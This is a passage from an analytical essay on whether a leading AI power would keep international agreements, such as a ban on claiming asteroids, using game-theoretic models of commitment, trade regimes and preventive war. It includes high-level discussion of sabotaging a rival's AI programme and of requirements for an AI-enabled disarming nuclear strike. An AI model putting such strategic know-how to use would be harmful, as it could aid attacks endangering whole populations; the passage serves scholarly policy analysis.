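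The new leader might hold back because the old one did, but it has a selfish reason to return the favour only if it may need favours itself later. Reciprocity normally depends on the threat of retaliation, and the new leader is as free from punishment as the old one was.

A better reason to keep an agreement is that its rules would be hard to rebuild. *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) follows Robert Keohane in assuming that international rules are much easier to keep than to create. A new leader that broke the Outer Space Treaty and later wanted it back would have to bring most of its members together again.

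Third parties could also deter cheating. Carvalho and colleagues cite the economist Giovanni Maggi's work on the World Trade Organization (WTO). Other countries learn of violations through the WTO's dispute procedure, so a country that cheats loses its reputation with all of them. Similarly, states with no mines of their own could refuse to buy metal from illegally claimed asteroids. This would lower g for every leader, including the current one. Such pressure works less well against a leader whose AI and robots can make nearly everything it used to import.

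Finally, the new leader may fear being overtaken too. It then faces the same inequality as the old leader did, with its own h. But if only the United States and China are in contention and the old leader never regains the lead, nobody can overtake the new leader, so it breaks the ban. Assuming that the old leader never regains the lead therefore fits a world in which third countries can also take the lead.

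With only two contenders, the new leader's fear has to be that the old one will return. Suppose they swap places with probability h each year. The ban now protects the old leader only until it is back in front, and the condition becomes

g ≤ δhℓ/(1−δ+δh).

The right-hand side is always smaller than ℓ, so when two states take turns leading, the ban survives only if it is worth more to the lagging state than breaking it is worth to the leader. With g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, the leader breaks the ban at every value of h. With g = 1, ℓ = 2 and δ = 0.95, the leader complies if it expects to lead for at most 19 years.

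ℓ may not exceed g for asteroids. If one state's taking an asteroid only means that the other loses it, ℓ equals g and no amount of patience is enough to sustain an agreement. ℓ is larger than g if a scramble would waste resources or risk a war, or if states dread being shut out of space more than they would enjoy having it to themselves.

### How a permanent last leader undoes the ban

Suppose everyone knows that state A will lose the lead to B, B will lose it to C, and C will then keep it forever. C's h is zero, so it breaks the ban. B knows that C will do this whatever B does, so B's ℓ is zero and B breaks the ban too. A can foresee this and breaks the ban today, even though the permanent leader is two changes of leader away. The same backward reasoning destroys cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds.

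Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives little weight to such last-round effects because small changes to the game can remove them. They may disappear if the timing of the last round is not common knowledge among the players. Real governments lack that knowledge, since they do not know whether any lead in AI will be permanent or who would hold it.

The possibility that the next leader will be permanent weakens the ban but doesn't necessarily end it. If the next leader is permanent with probability p, and a permanent leader always breaks the ban, the current leader can expect only (1−p)ℓ. At h = 0.25, with the other numbers as in the first example, the current leader complies if 1 ≤ 2.375(1−p), which means p can be at most about 0.58.

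That calculation puts only the next leader in doubt. If every later leader also has a chance p of being permanent, the old leader's protection could end at any later change of leadership, and the condition becomes

g ≤ δh(1−p)ℓ/(1−δ+δhp).

The leader now complies only if p is about 0.19 or less. A government that puts the chance of permanence at one in four each time the lead changes hands would break the ban, even though it expects to lose its own lead within four years.

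The current leader may also come to believe that its lead is permanent. Take the government from the discussion of forecasts, which starts with a 10% belief that its lead will never end and otherwise expects an h of 0.5. At first it puts the chance of losing the lead within a year at 45%. After five years in front it puts the chance at 11%, just above the 10.5% threshold, and after six years at only 6%. It therefore keeps the ban for six years and breaks it in the seventh, even though neither its rivals nor the value of the asteroids has changed. The follower could infer very little from the leader's early compliance about whether it would keep the ban later.

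### Compromise between parties that take turns in power

Economists have studied a similar problem within countries, where one party holds power for a while and then loses it. In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul model two parties that divide a pie of fixed size in every period, forever. The party in power can divide it as it likes. Power moves between the parties at random, and a party in power can be stronger or weaker. No court enforces a fair division, so any compromise has to rest on what each party expects to happen later.

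For example, suppose the pie never grows and each party's satisfaction is the square root of its share. A party's satisfaction is then 0.71 with half the pie, 1 with all of it and 0 with none. Compared with an equal split, a party gains 0.29 by taking everything while in power and loses 0.71 by getting nothing while out of power, so ℓ is more than twice g. If taking everything ends the compromise for good and δ is 0.9, an equal split holds as long as a party expects to stay in power for no more than about 12.7 periods.

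The parties need not split the pie equally. In the version published as *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the share of the party in power depends on its present strength and on whether it has been stronger since it last took office. A party at a new peak of strength is more tempted to take everything, and the others can dissuade it by conceding a larger share, which it can then keep when its strength declines. A leader at the height of its advantage in AI might similarly accept rules that gave it the best mining sites and let it keep them after its lead had narrowed. A total ban is more likely to break down because it leaves no room for such a concession.

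Dixit and his co-authors also found that requiring a supermajority, which is meant to restrain the party in power, can lead to less compromise. Safeguards can weaken the asteroid ban too. If a state that has fallen behind is already safe from the worst consequences of a scramble, ℓ is smaller and the leader has less to fear from breaking the ban.

Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, concluded that a leader that expects to lose power behaves better than one that expects to keep it. This contradicts a well-known argument by the economists Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire that a ruler who expects to stay governs better than a "roving bandit", since the ruler will be around to live with the results. In the 2011 paper's model, several groups work and produce, and the group in power decides who consumes what. If that group seizes everything, the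 other groups stop working, and from then on each group has only what it can produce for itself while in power.

A group that seizes everything is better off the longer it expects to remain in power. With two groups and a discount factor of 0.9, its future after the seizure is worth 5.1 if the ruling group has a 60% chance of staying in power each period, and 6.4 if the chance is 90%. The unit is what a group gets from one period in power on its own production. The value of a full compromise is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on who is in power. More persistent power therefore makes the full compromise harder to sustain.

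A group that has lost power still works and consumes, so the others can still reward or punish it. A state that has lost its lead in AI also still exists. The chance of losing the lead therefore belongs in h and should not lower δ, except for a government that would fall along with the lead. The intuition that a shorter lead makes cooperation harder comes from treating a loss of power as the end of the game. In that case, a leader with δ = 0.95 and a 20% chance of losing its lead should behave as if δ were 0.76.

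Leaders may still not want shorter leads. In the numerical examples of Acemoglu and colleagues, both groups prefer frequent changes of power if they must choose before knowing who will start in power, but once one group is in power, more frequent changes no longer benefit both. A leader could agree with a follower that regular turnover would make agreements more reliable and still do everything it can to stay ahead.

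Two related models qualify the argument. *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2012) compares public spending that a government must approve again each period with spending that continues until somebody changes it. Continuing programmes did better when the parties were patient and power changed hands often. A treaty resembles a continuing programme, since each new leader inherits it. In *On Dynamic Compromise* (Bowen and Zahran, 2009), legislators sustain a compromise only when discounting is neither too small nor too large. So more patience doesn't help in every model, although it does in the asteroid example.

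### Trade rules when the leading country can change

The model by Carvalho and colleagues comes closest to the situation of an AI leader. In each period, one leading country chooses whether world trade follows a rules-based regime, in which every country follows common rules like those of the WTO, or a power-based regime, in which countries bargain one by one and stronger countries get better terms.

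The leading country can be a hegemon or merely dominant, and all the other countries are subordinate. Subordinate countries prefer rules, which protect them from exploitation. A dominant country prefers to rely on power in the short run, because it can demand better terms and the others will still trade with it. A hegemon is so much stronger that the others won't trade with it unless rules restrain it, because their companies would have to invest in exports before trading starts, and the hegemon could then break the agreement and demand more. The hegemon therefore gains by binding itself to rules.

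Each period starts with the regime the previous leader left. Moving from power to rules costs the leader c, which covers negotiating with the other countries and building institutions. Keeping or abolishing the rules is free. A hegemon always becomes merely dominant before it can lose the lead. A dominant country can become a hegemon, stay dominant or be replaced by another dominant country.

Carvalho and colleagues look for equilibria in which a leader's choice depends only on its present position and the regime it inherits. Countries therefore do not punish or reward each other for past behaviour. A leader that abolishes the rules risks only that its successor will inherit a world without them. Three patterns are possible if countries in the same position behave alike and do not randomise.

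| Equilibrium | What a hegemon does | What a dominant country does |
|---|---|---|
| Rules-based | Creates rules if there are none, and keeps them | Keeps the rules it inherits but never creates any |
| Cyclic | Creates rules if there are none, and keeps them | Abolishes the rules |
| Power-based | Does not pay to create rules | Does not create rules, and may or may not keep them if they exist |

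The rules-based equilibrium requires a moderate c. If c is very high, even a hegemon won't incur it. If c is very low, each leader picks the regime that suits it at the time, because the choice hardly binds anyone later. ℓ also vanishes in this case. A dominant country has little reason to preserve rules that the next hegemon would rebuild with almost no effort.

Countries must also be patient enough, and the lead must change hands often enough. The paper's numerical example shows that longer leads require more patience. Each of two countries gets 1 under rules. If the dominant country chooses power, it gets 1.1 and the other gets 0.8, so the gain g is 0.1 and the loss ℓ is 0.2. Leaving hegemons aside, two states that take turns leading can sustain rules if δ ≥ 1/(1+h), where δ measures patience and h is the chance that the lead changes hands each period. If the lead changes every period,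 a δ of 0.5 is enough. An expected lead of five periods requires about 0.83, and one of a hundred periods requires 0.99.

The full model, which includes hegemons, behaves similarly. As Carvalho and colleagues raised the chance that a dominant country stays dominant from 10% to 99%, the range of costs and discount factors that supported rules shrank at each step, and it had almost disappeared at 99%. They also proved that for any discount factor below 1, no dominant country keeps the rules once its chance of staying dominant passes some threshold below 100%. Rules can also survive where hegemons hardly ever appear, provided that the lead changes hands very often.

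In this model, a hegemon is still needed to create rules. A dominant country never takes on the burden of creating them, c, however small it is, because it does better in the short run without rules and would rather leave the burden to someone else. Once the rules have collapsed, the world has to wait for a hegemon to restore them. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that a stable world economy needs a hegemon, but in this model existing rules can last without one.

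### Would an AI leader count as a hegemon?

An AI leader could be vastly stronger than everyone else and still be only "dominant" in this sense. A hegemon favors rules because it needs weaker countries to take part, but a state that mines asteroids with its own robots does not need them. Its short-run interest is to break the ban, however large its lead. The result that a hegemon always keeps the rules it inherits would therefore not apply to it.

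The ban has the advantage that it already exists. In some of the power-based equilibria, no leader would find it worthwhile to create rules, yet every leader would keep them if an exceptional event had put them in place. Carvalho and colleagues report that this happens under a wider range of conditions as turnover becomes more likely, even without any hegemons. States agreed on the ban when none could mine an asteroid, and later leaders have inherited it without having to establish it. If one of them broke it, no leader of the dominant kind would find it worthwhile to restore it.

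The biggest obstacle to applying the model to AI is that it rules out any "final state" of the world, so no country can lead forever. That assumption is mild for trade, where no country has ever kept first place permanently, but for AI it excludes the possibility that worries people most. Even a modest chance of a permanent leader can undo the ban.

One extension lets a dominant country prolong its lead by choosing power. This gives the country another reason to abolish the rules, but also two reasons to keep them. It is more likely to stay in front long enough to become a hegemon, and a hegemon wants rules. And if it does lose the lead, its successor will prolong its own lead in the same way, so the country may stay at the bottom for longer. In the paper's simulations, these effects roughly cancelled out. Even when choosing power removed all risk of losing the lead, the conditions for keeping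 the rules hardly changed.

This last result would not apply to the asteroids. A dominant country that is certain to stay ahead has no successor to fear, so only the prospect of becoming a hegemon can make it keep the rules. An AI leader that never needs other countries to take part has no such prospect. If breaking the ban also guaranteed its lead, it would break the ban, so attempts to lock in a lead can reverse the whole argument.

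### Passing through a period of equality

Before a rival overtakes the leader, the two will probably be about equal for a time. Carvalho and colleagues add a state of the world in which two dominant countries lead together and each chooses between rules and power. The countries' short-run payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

When two countries are equally powerful and the rules need the support of both, the rules can survive as long as cheating isn't too profitable, because either country would destroy them by cheating. If one country can uphold the rules alone, there is no equilibrium in which both reliably do so, since each would leave the work to the other. A dominant country that expects this second kind of equality has little reason to keep the rules beforehand, unless it has a good chance of becoming a hegemon. The ban on appropriation seems closer to the case where both are needed,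 since it is hard to imagine the United States leaving the remaining asteroids alone if China began claiming them.

Rules do better in a world of many small powers, because those powers have less to gain from exploiting others. But if they would always restore broken rules, a dominant country has less reason to preserve the rules now, since it can break them and expect them to be restored later. Rules last best when the small powers keep whatever rules they inherit, whether good or bad.

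A leader that is about to abolish the rules might accept a weaker version, which Carvalho and colleagues call "rules-lite". They show that there is a smallest concession that keeps every dominant country in the agreement. In their simulation, subordinate countries lose 0.2 for every 0.1 that the leader gains, and at the largest concession a dominant country gets everything it would have taken by force. For the asteroids, a rules-lite treaty might let the leader mine a limited number of sites without owning them. Its rivals would have to decide whether keeping the rest of the ban was worth that concession, knowing that they would have the same privilege if they took the lead.

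### A long shadow makes bargaining harder

States also have to agree on what a rule says, and caring about the future can make that harder. In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, and each holds out for the one it prefers. Once one gives in, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can cheat on the deal.

In the second phase, patience helps in the usual way. Suppose the deal is worth z per year to a state. By cheating, it gets a per year until the other side reacts, d years later, and then loses c per year for good. With a discount rate of r per year, it keeps the deal when

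rd ≤ ln[(a+c)/(a−z)].

With a = 2, c = 1 and an even deal of z = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.69. At a discount rate of 10%, the deal holds if the other side reacts within 6.9 years, and at 5% the limit doubles. At 10%, a state with a poor deal of z = 0.1 cheats unless the other side reacts within 4.6 years, so lopsided deals are harder to enforce.

In the bargaining phase, patience has the opposite effect. A state that cares about the distant future gains more from winning the better deal and minds a delay less, so it holds out longer. In one of Fearon's examples, the states disagree over a stake of 1 per year and each loses 5 per year until they settle. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is 0.1/r years, where r is the discount rate. That is one year at a rate of 10%, two years at 5% and ten years at 1%.

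This result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. When states can propose any division, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays. Fearon claims only that a long shadow of the future will sometimes produce a standoff that hurts both sides. He also points out that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect someone to break. If both sides thought the American lead in AI was permanent, China would have little reason to negotiate new limits on what the United States may do in space.

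The old ban on appropriation leaves much to negotiate, such as whether a company may own the metal it mines from an asteroid. A leader that expects to fall behind has a reason to settle such questions while it is still strong enough to get good terms, but the follower has a reason to wait, since its terms should improve as it catches up.

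## When would the same expectation make it break the agreement?

In the asteroid examples, breaking the ban gave the leader some extra income but did not change its chance of losing the lead. Suppose instead that breaking the ban let the leader use this year's advantage to try to make its lead permanent. The worse it expects to fare after a rival overtakes it, the more that attempt is worth, so the same expectation that led it to keep the ban may now lead it to break the ban.

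### A promise the follower cannot make

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) models a rising state and a declining state that divide something valuable in every period. The rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. War lowers the declining state's payoff by c, and the winner takes everything from then on. The rising state would win with probability p₁ today and a higher probability, p₂, from the next period on.

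Once it is stronger, the rising state will demand so much that the declining state only just prefers accepting to fighting. It may promise today to ask for less, but nobody could hold it to that. The most it can credibly offer is everything there is to divide in the current period. This is not enough, and the declining state attacks, when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1−δ)².

Both sides in this model know how strong each is now and how strong each will be, and both would do better with a peaceful division that lasted. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects the other side to attack later.

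The prospect of damage from war deters a patient state less than one might think. If the declining state avoids war now, its rival will later exploit that state's fear of war to demand more, so the declining state ends up losing much of that amount anyway. With δ = 0.95 and a rival whose chance of winning is about to rise from 30% to 70%, the declining state fights unless the war would do it damage equal to at least 13 periods' worth of everything in dispute, out of only 20 for the whole discounted future.

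Powell (2006) showed that the argument covers much more than war. It applies whenever two parties cannot commit to future divisions, each can use some kind of power to lock in a share, using that power destroys part of the benefits, and the amounts they can lock in change over time. In a version where the declining state makes the offers and both sides are very patient, it fights if

Δ(1−d) > d,

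where Δ is the jump in the rival's chance of winning and d is the fraction that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 10%, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half, no jump is large enough.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. At d = 10%, a follower whose chances rise by 40 percentage points in one year provokes an attack, but one that gains 4 points a year for ten years need not, because it can compensate the leader along the way. So a leader that expects its AI advantage to shrink gradually has a weaker preventive motive (a reason to act against a rival now because the rival will be stronger later) than one that expects a sudden breakthrough abroad.

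A large enough advantage for whoever strikes first can break an agreement even if neither side is in decline. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live side by side, the threat of retaliation cannot keep the peace, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Between states, no peace agreement is self-enforcing if striking first raises the chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon thinks this extreme case is rare and that first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. An AI breakthrough that would let either side disarm the other would come close to the extreme case.

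A rising state that can give up some of its strength may prefer to do so if that spares it an attack. For example, a follower in AI could accept a cap on its computing power, though the leader would have to be able to verify compliance.

### The dark side of the future

Patience makes cooperation easier in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in Fearon's model it makes war more likely, because a patient state cares more about the bad terms it would face later. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested this on 72 students.

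The students played in anonymous pairs. In each period, player A offered player B a share of one dollar, which B could accept or reject. Rejecting the offer triggered a lottery that cost each player 20 cents and gave the winner the whole dollar in that period and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first period and 70% afterwards, so B was the declining side. After each period, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. The chance of continuing, which serves as δ, was 0.3 for half the students and 0.7 for the others. Each student played against all 11 others in the session and then played them all again.

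With these numbers, Fearon's condition switches at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.3, B should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents. At 0.7, B should refuse even the full dollar, because the lottery is worth about $2.13 and accepting at most $1.56. The table shows how often B rejected the first-period offer in the second series.

| First-period offers | Rejected at δ = 0.3 | Rejected at δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
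| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| At least 50 cents | 45% | 61% |
| At least 70 cents | 35% | 61% |

Over all offers the difference is weak, with a one-sided p-value of 0.08. For offers of 70 cents or more it is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The first series showed almost no difference over all offers (55% and 54%), so the students seem to have needed practice. Tingley also ran the δ = 0.7 version with a game theory class. Students who had heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject, but the 95% interval runs from −5 to 25, so the lecture may have had no effect.

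The model correctly predicts that B will accept fewer generous offers at 0.7 than at 0.3, but its acceptance rates are wrong. It predicts that B will accept almost every generous offer at 0.3 and reject every one at 0.7, and the students did neither. Governments also get no practice round, and a war would cost them far more than a fifth of one period's income. Above all, the lottery gave B a sure way to settle the matter for good, at known odds, while an AI leader would have to find such a way.

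### Disabling the follower's programme

A leader trying to lock in its advantage has limited time. It has each new capability to itself only for about the length of the lag, a matter of months, though it may stay ahead for years.

The most direct attempt is to stop the follower's AI programme. In Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson mentions cyberattacks as a way for a leading company to hold back its rivals. A government could also use missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that no AI developer can currently defend against sabotage or a missile strike by a powerful state, and that either could stop work in a data centre almost immediately.

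Such an attack fits easily within the lag, but its effects would wear off, so the leader would have to keep attacking. AI also advances through better algorithms and chips, which do not depend on any one building, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without big data centres. If the follower makes progress 25% faster than the leader, the leader would have to halt the follower's work for about two and a half months of every year to keep the lag from shrinking.

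It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could do that much damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few have had a severe effect, even in wars between states with skilled hackers. This record mostly predates AI that can attack networks on its own. By July 2026, such AI could complete most of a simulated attack on a company. But AI also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses. If cyberattacks fail, the leader's remaining option is to bomb a nuclear-armed state.

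The follower can use the same weapons, and it may have a stronger motive. A leader close to a decisive advantage is the rising power, and it is the side that cannot promise restraint. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument here and argues that the risk of war is significant in the period before one state develops superintelligence. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), foreign governments might fear "trampling", in which the United States would use such an advantage to threaten their countries' survival. They might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

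Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors think this danger could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they warn that a state with a monopoly on advanced AI "could reshape world affairs on its own terms", as quoted by Amadori and colleagues. Rivals would therefore want to wreck any project that came close. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the paper proposes a deterrence system called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states would threaten covert sabotage first, then open cyberattacks, and strikes on data centres as a last resort. If everyone expected this, nobody would make a bid for superintelligence. The threat would also cost each state much less than a race.

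Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM deserves further study, partly because a delay would give researchers time to make AI safer, but they doubt it would be stable. Deterrence works only on a leader that believes its rivals would risk a war over AI. Better security could rule out sabotage and leave missiles as the only option, and a follower might then bomb the wrong data centre because the leader had hidden the right one. States might also train their AI to work against rival countries, which could make it more dangerous to everyone. The two philosophers do not decide whether MAIM or an open race would be more likely to cause nuclear war.

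The leader's decision depends heavily on whether the follower would notice a violation in time to stop it. Outsiders can see little of a company's best model when the company uses it only internally, and a threat to sabotage a project no longer deters the leader once the project has succeeded.

### Defeating nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues also quote, wrote that the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains how this might come about by the mid-2030s. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to meet six requirements at the same time:

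- keep the victim from launching its missiles on warning of an attack
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
- shoot down whatever it still manages to launch
- overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale argues that all this is physically possible but has been too expensive. AI could make it affordable by doing most of the design and engineering. Radar satellites might spot submarines' wakes, laser satellites might detect the submarines themselves down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors could be kept in orbit to stop surviving missiles. With more accurate missiles, the attacker could use much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken the taboo.

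The argument depends on what each side must spend to counter the other's weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. Pimpale imagines that the leader's interceptors fall to $100,000, which would reverse the ratio. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The richer side could win at equal prices, but it would be expensive.

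Even a tenfold reduction is ambitious. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American launch companies, where research and development made up 28–48% of spending, administration 21–22%, and the cost of producing and delivering what they sold 31–51%. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by roughly 70–80%. But Pimpale gives reasons to expect large savings in production. For example, a star tracker, the sensor a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

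Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment expect deterrence to survive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy called it a key check on the ability of technologically powerful states to impose their preferences on weaker ones. Rodriguez, the interviewer, summarises their view that a 95% effective first strike, which would leave 30 of 600 warheads, would still be an enormous gamble.

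*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this gamble. If a first strike succeeds with probability π, costs I to attempt and brings damage D if it fails, it pays only when the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1−π)D)/π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth more than about 6 if the strike has a 95% chance of success, and more than 102 if it has a 50% chance. The paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this restraint, because the first state with an obedient AGI would dominate every field and leave nobody able to retaliate. That is true only if AGI can defeat nuclear weapons. If some of the follower's missiles would survive, D also counts against a bid for dominance through AI.

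Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class ballistic-missile submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031. The paper warns that a defender who builds this slowly could not keep up with the weaknesses that an enemy's AI discovers. But the attacker has to build things too. The United States plans to launch the first of its new radar satellites in 2028, and a fleet of satellites, drones and interceptors would take years to build and be hard to hide. With a lag of at most eight months, the follower would have equally capable AI long before the fleet was ready, and could use it to design cheaper missiles and better hiding places. This route therefore needs either a lag of several years or AI that cuts construction to months. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress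 could create dangerous periods before states have time to adapt.

The follower would probably react long before the leader was ready. Pimpale expects the follower to build more silos, submarines and launchers, raise its alert level or sabotage the leader's AI. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a state worried about its ability to retaliate may decide to launch on warning. Horowitz (2026) finds that the more states trust their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. A follower that has lost confidence in its ability to retaliate may even automate the decision to launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and suggests that this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. So a leader can make an accidental nuclear war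 more likely just by seeming to seek a disarming strike.

A treaty could limit satellites and interceptors, but Pimpale thinks the leader would have no incentive to join because only the follower would gain. This overlooks a leader that expects to be the follower by the time the weapons are ready. It would want the limits for the same reason it might want to keep the asteroid ban.

### Claiming the resources of space

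A leader could also claim resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a state that controlled most of the solar system would have far more energy than all the others combined. Davidson thinks seizing these resources could entrench a state's dominance, but could create it only if the contest were winner-takes-all, so that a state with 60% of world output could take, say, more than 90% of the resources. If each state took a share in proportion to its output, the division would lock in the existing balance.

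Whether the winner takes all depends largely on how fast the claims grow compared with the lag. Suppose that two states expand into space at the same exponential rate, that each keeps whatever it reaches first, and that the follower starts six months later. When everything has been claimed, the leader holds these shares:

| Holdings double every | Leader's final share |
|---|---|
| Year | 59% |
| 3 months | 80% |
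| Month | 98% |

If machines in space double in number about once a year, as Binder estimates, a six-month lead gives the leading side a modest majority. The contest would be close to winner-takes-all only if the machines could copy themselves within a month or so.

The expansion would take much longer than the lag. Increasing a state's energy use a billionfold takes 30 doublings, or 30 years at one a year. The leader does not have to keep its technology secret throughout, since a head start is enough to stay ahead if both sides expand at the same rate. But a follower that learned to expand faster could still overtake the leader.

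Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses by rivals, who might well fight if they expected the seizure to leave them powerless. The leader could promise to respect their sovereignty afterwards, and Davidson thinks it might find a way to make that promise credible. If it didn't, the rivals would face the commitment problem again. Fearon describes a similar difficulty with strategic territory, where a state may refuse even a small concession because losing the land would make the next demand harder to resist. He adds that this leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer changes the balance of power abruptly. Most of the solar system comes in many pieces, so two states could divide it step by step. That would be harder if a few sites mattered far more than the rest.

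Seizing resources requires no attack on anyone, which makes it more tempting than sabotage or a nuclear strike and makes the ban on appropriation unusually fragile. A leader that would otherwise keep the ban because it may need the ban's protection later might break it if it could seize enough of the solar system to never need that protection.

### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any state would get far enough ahead to try these things. They write that the advantage from better AI may grow gradually, so that AI at level 30 could defeat a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, whereas people who favour a race seem to imagine that at some level of capability, a one-level lead will be enough to dominate any rival. They also cite a historical argument by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers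 of the most important weapons, which a better model does not supply by itself.

Getting 15 levels ahead would be hard if the follower could copy or steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on RAND's five-level security scale, well short of what would be needed to stop a determined state. They also mention the argument that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which would make catching up easier than moving ahead.

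Very rapid progress weakens this argument. If AI were improving itself, a lag of a few months could span many levels, and the leader might use its advantage before the thieves had the stolen model running. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that rushed development makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no state has the advantage. So the conditions that would give a leader the best chance of lock-in also make failure more dangerous.

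They reduce their case to a game between two states. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They had first set the payoff for racing alone at 4, but lowered it because a decisive advantage might not materialise. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking, this is right, but racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that a state makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. They give good reasons for this claim, such as the mistrust that racing creates, but the payoffs do not establish it.

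### How good the odds must be

A numerical example shows when a leader would gamble. Let δ be 0.95 and let h, the yearly chance of losing the lead, be 0.25. While ahead, the leader gets 3 a year if it breaks a rule and 2 if it complies. Once a rival has overtaken it, the former leader gets 1.5 a year if the rule has survived and 1 if it hasn't.

Complying is worth this year's 2 plus the discounted value of next year's position. With probability 0.75 the leader is still ahead and faces the same prospects as before. Otherwise it gets 1.5 a year for ever, which is worth 1.5/0.05 = 30. If V is the value of complying, then

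V = 2 + 0.95 × (0.75V + 0.25 × 30),

which gives V = 31.7. The same calculation for breaking the rule, with 3 in place of 2 and 20 in place of 30, gives 27.0. So the leader complies if it cannot lock in its position. Permanent dominance, at 3 a year for ever, would be worth 60.

Now suppose the leader can break the rule and try for permanent dominance, with a chance q of success. If failure has no consequences beyond those of breaking the rule, the leader gains by trying when 60q + 27.0(1−q) is more than 31.7, which means q above about 14%. If failure leaves the leader with nothing, 60q must exceed 31.7, so q has to be above 53%.

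Both thresholds depend heavily on how bad it is to be second. In the next table, the rule's protection is always worth 0.5 a year to a former leader, and only the general level of the former leader's income changes.

| Former leader's yearly income, with and without the rule | Value of complying | Chance needed if failure is cheap | Chance needed if failure is worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1.5 | 40.0 | 19% | 67% |
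| 1.5 and 1 | 31.7 | 14% | 53% |
| 0.5 and 0 | 15.2 | 10% | 25% |

A leader that expects its successor to treat it harshly will accept a gamble that is three times as likely to ruin it as to succeed.

The expected length of the lead matters less. If h rises to 0.5, so that the leader expects to lose the lead sooner, the thresholds become 20% and 52%. The rule is then more valuable to the leader, who needs better odds to justify an attempt that requires little sacrifice. A lower h is more dangerous for the rule, because at 0.1 the leader breaks it even with no chance of lock-in. Greater patience also has mixed effects, with thresholds of 23% and 51% at δ = 0.99. This differs from Tingley's experiment because the leader here has a rule worth preserving.

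Nuclear weapons change the result far more. If a failed strike were ten times as bad for the leader as permanent dominance would be good, so that failure counted as −600, the strike would need a 96% chance of success to be worthwhile. A leader might reasonably decide against a strike for that reason and still make a quiet claim to the asteroids with a 20% chance of success.

Slow attempts are also less attractive, because a rival may overtake the leader before they are finished. With the original numbers and little loss from failure, a method that is certain to work once ready is worth breaking the rule for only if it will be ready within about 5.7 years. For a method with an even chance of working, the limit is about 3.7 years. A leader with an h of 0.25 has only a 10% chance of still being ahead in eight years, around when Pimpale thinks a disarming strike might become possible. Sabotage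 is fast enough, but its effects don't last.

The follower can influence this choice. An unconditional promise to honour the ban would remove the leader's reason to keep it. But a credible promise not to threaten the leader's survival or basic prosperity after overtaking it would raise the leader's later income with or without the ban, and so make lock-in less tempting. The follower therefore does best to promise decent treatment unconditionally, but to honour the ban only if the leader has kept it. In Fearon's model, the promise of decent treatment is hard to believe because nobody can make the follower keep its word once it is ahead.

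## Would an agreement to pause AI hold while one side is ahead?

The leader gives up more by complying with an agreement to slow or pause AI than with the ban on claiming asteroids, because the ban leaves it free to keep improving its AI, which is the source of its lead. But an agreement limiting AI can protect both sides from a disaster that neither could escape, which gives the leader a reason to comply that doesn't depend on who is ahead later.

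### The proposals of 2026

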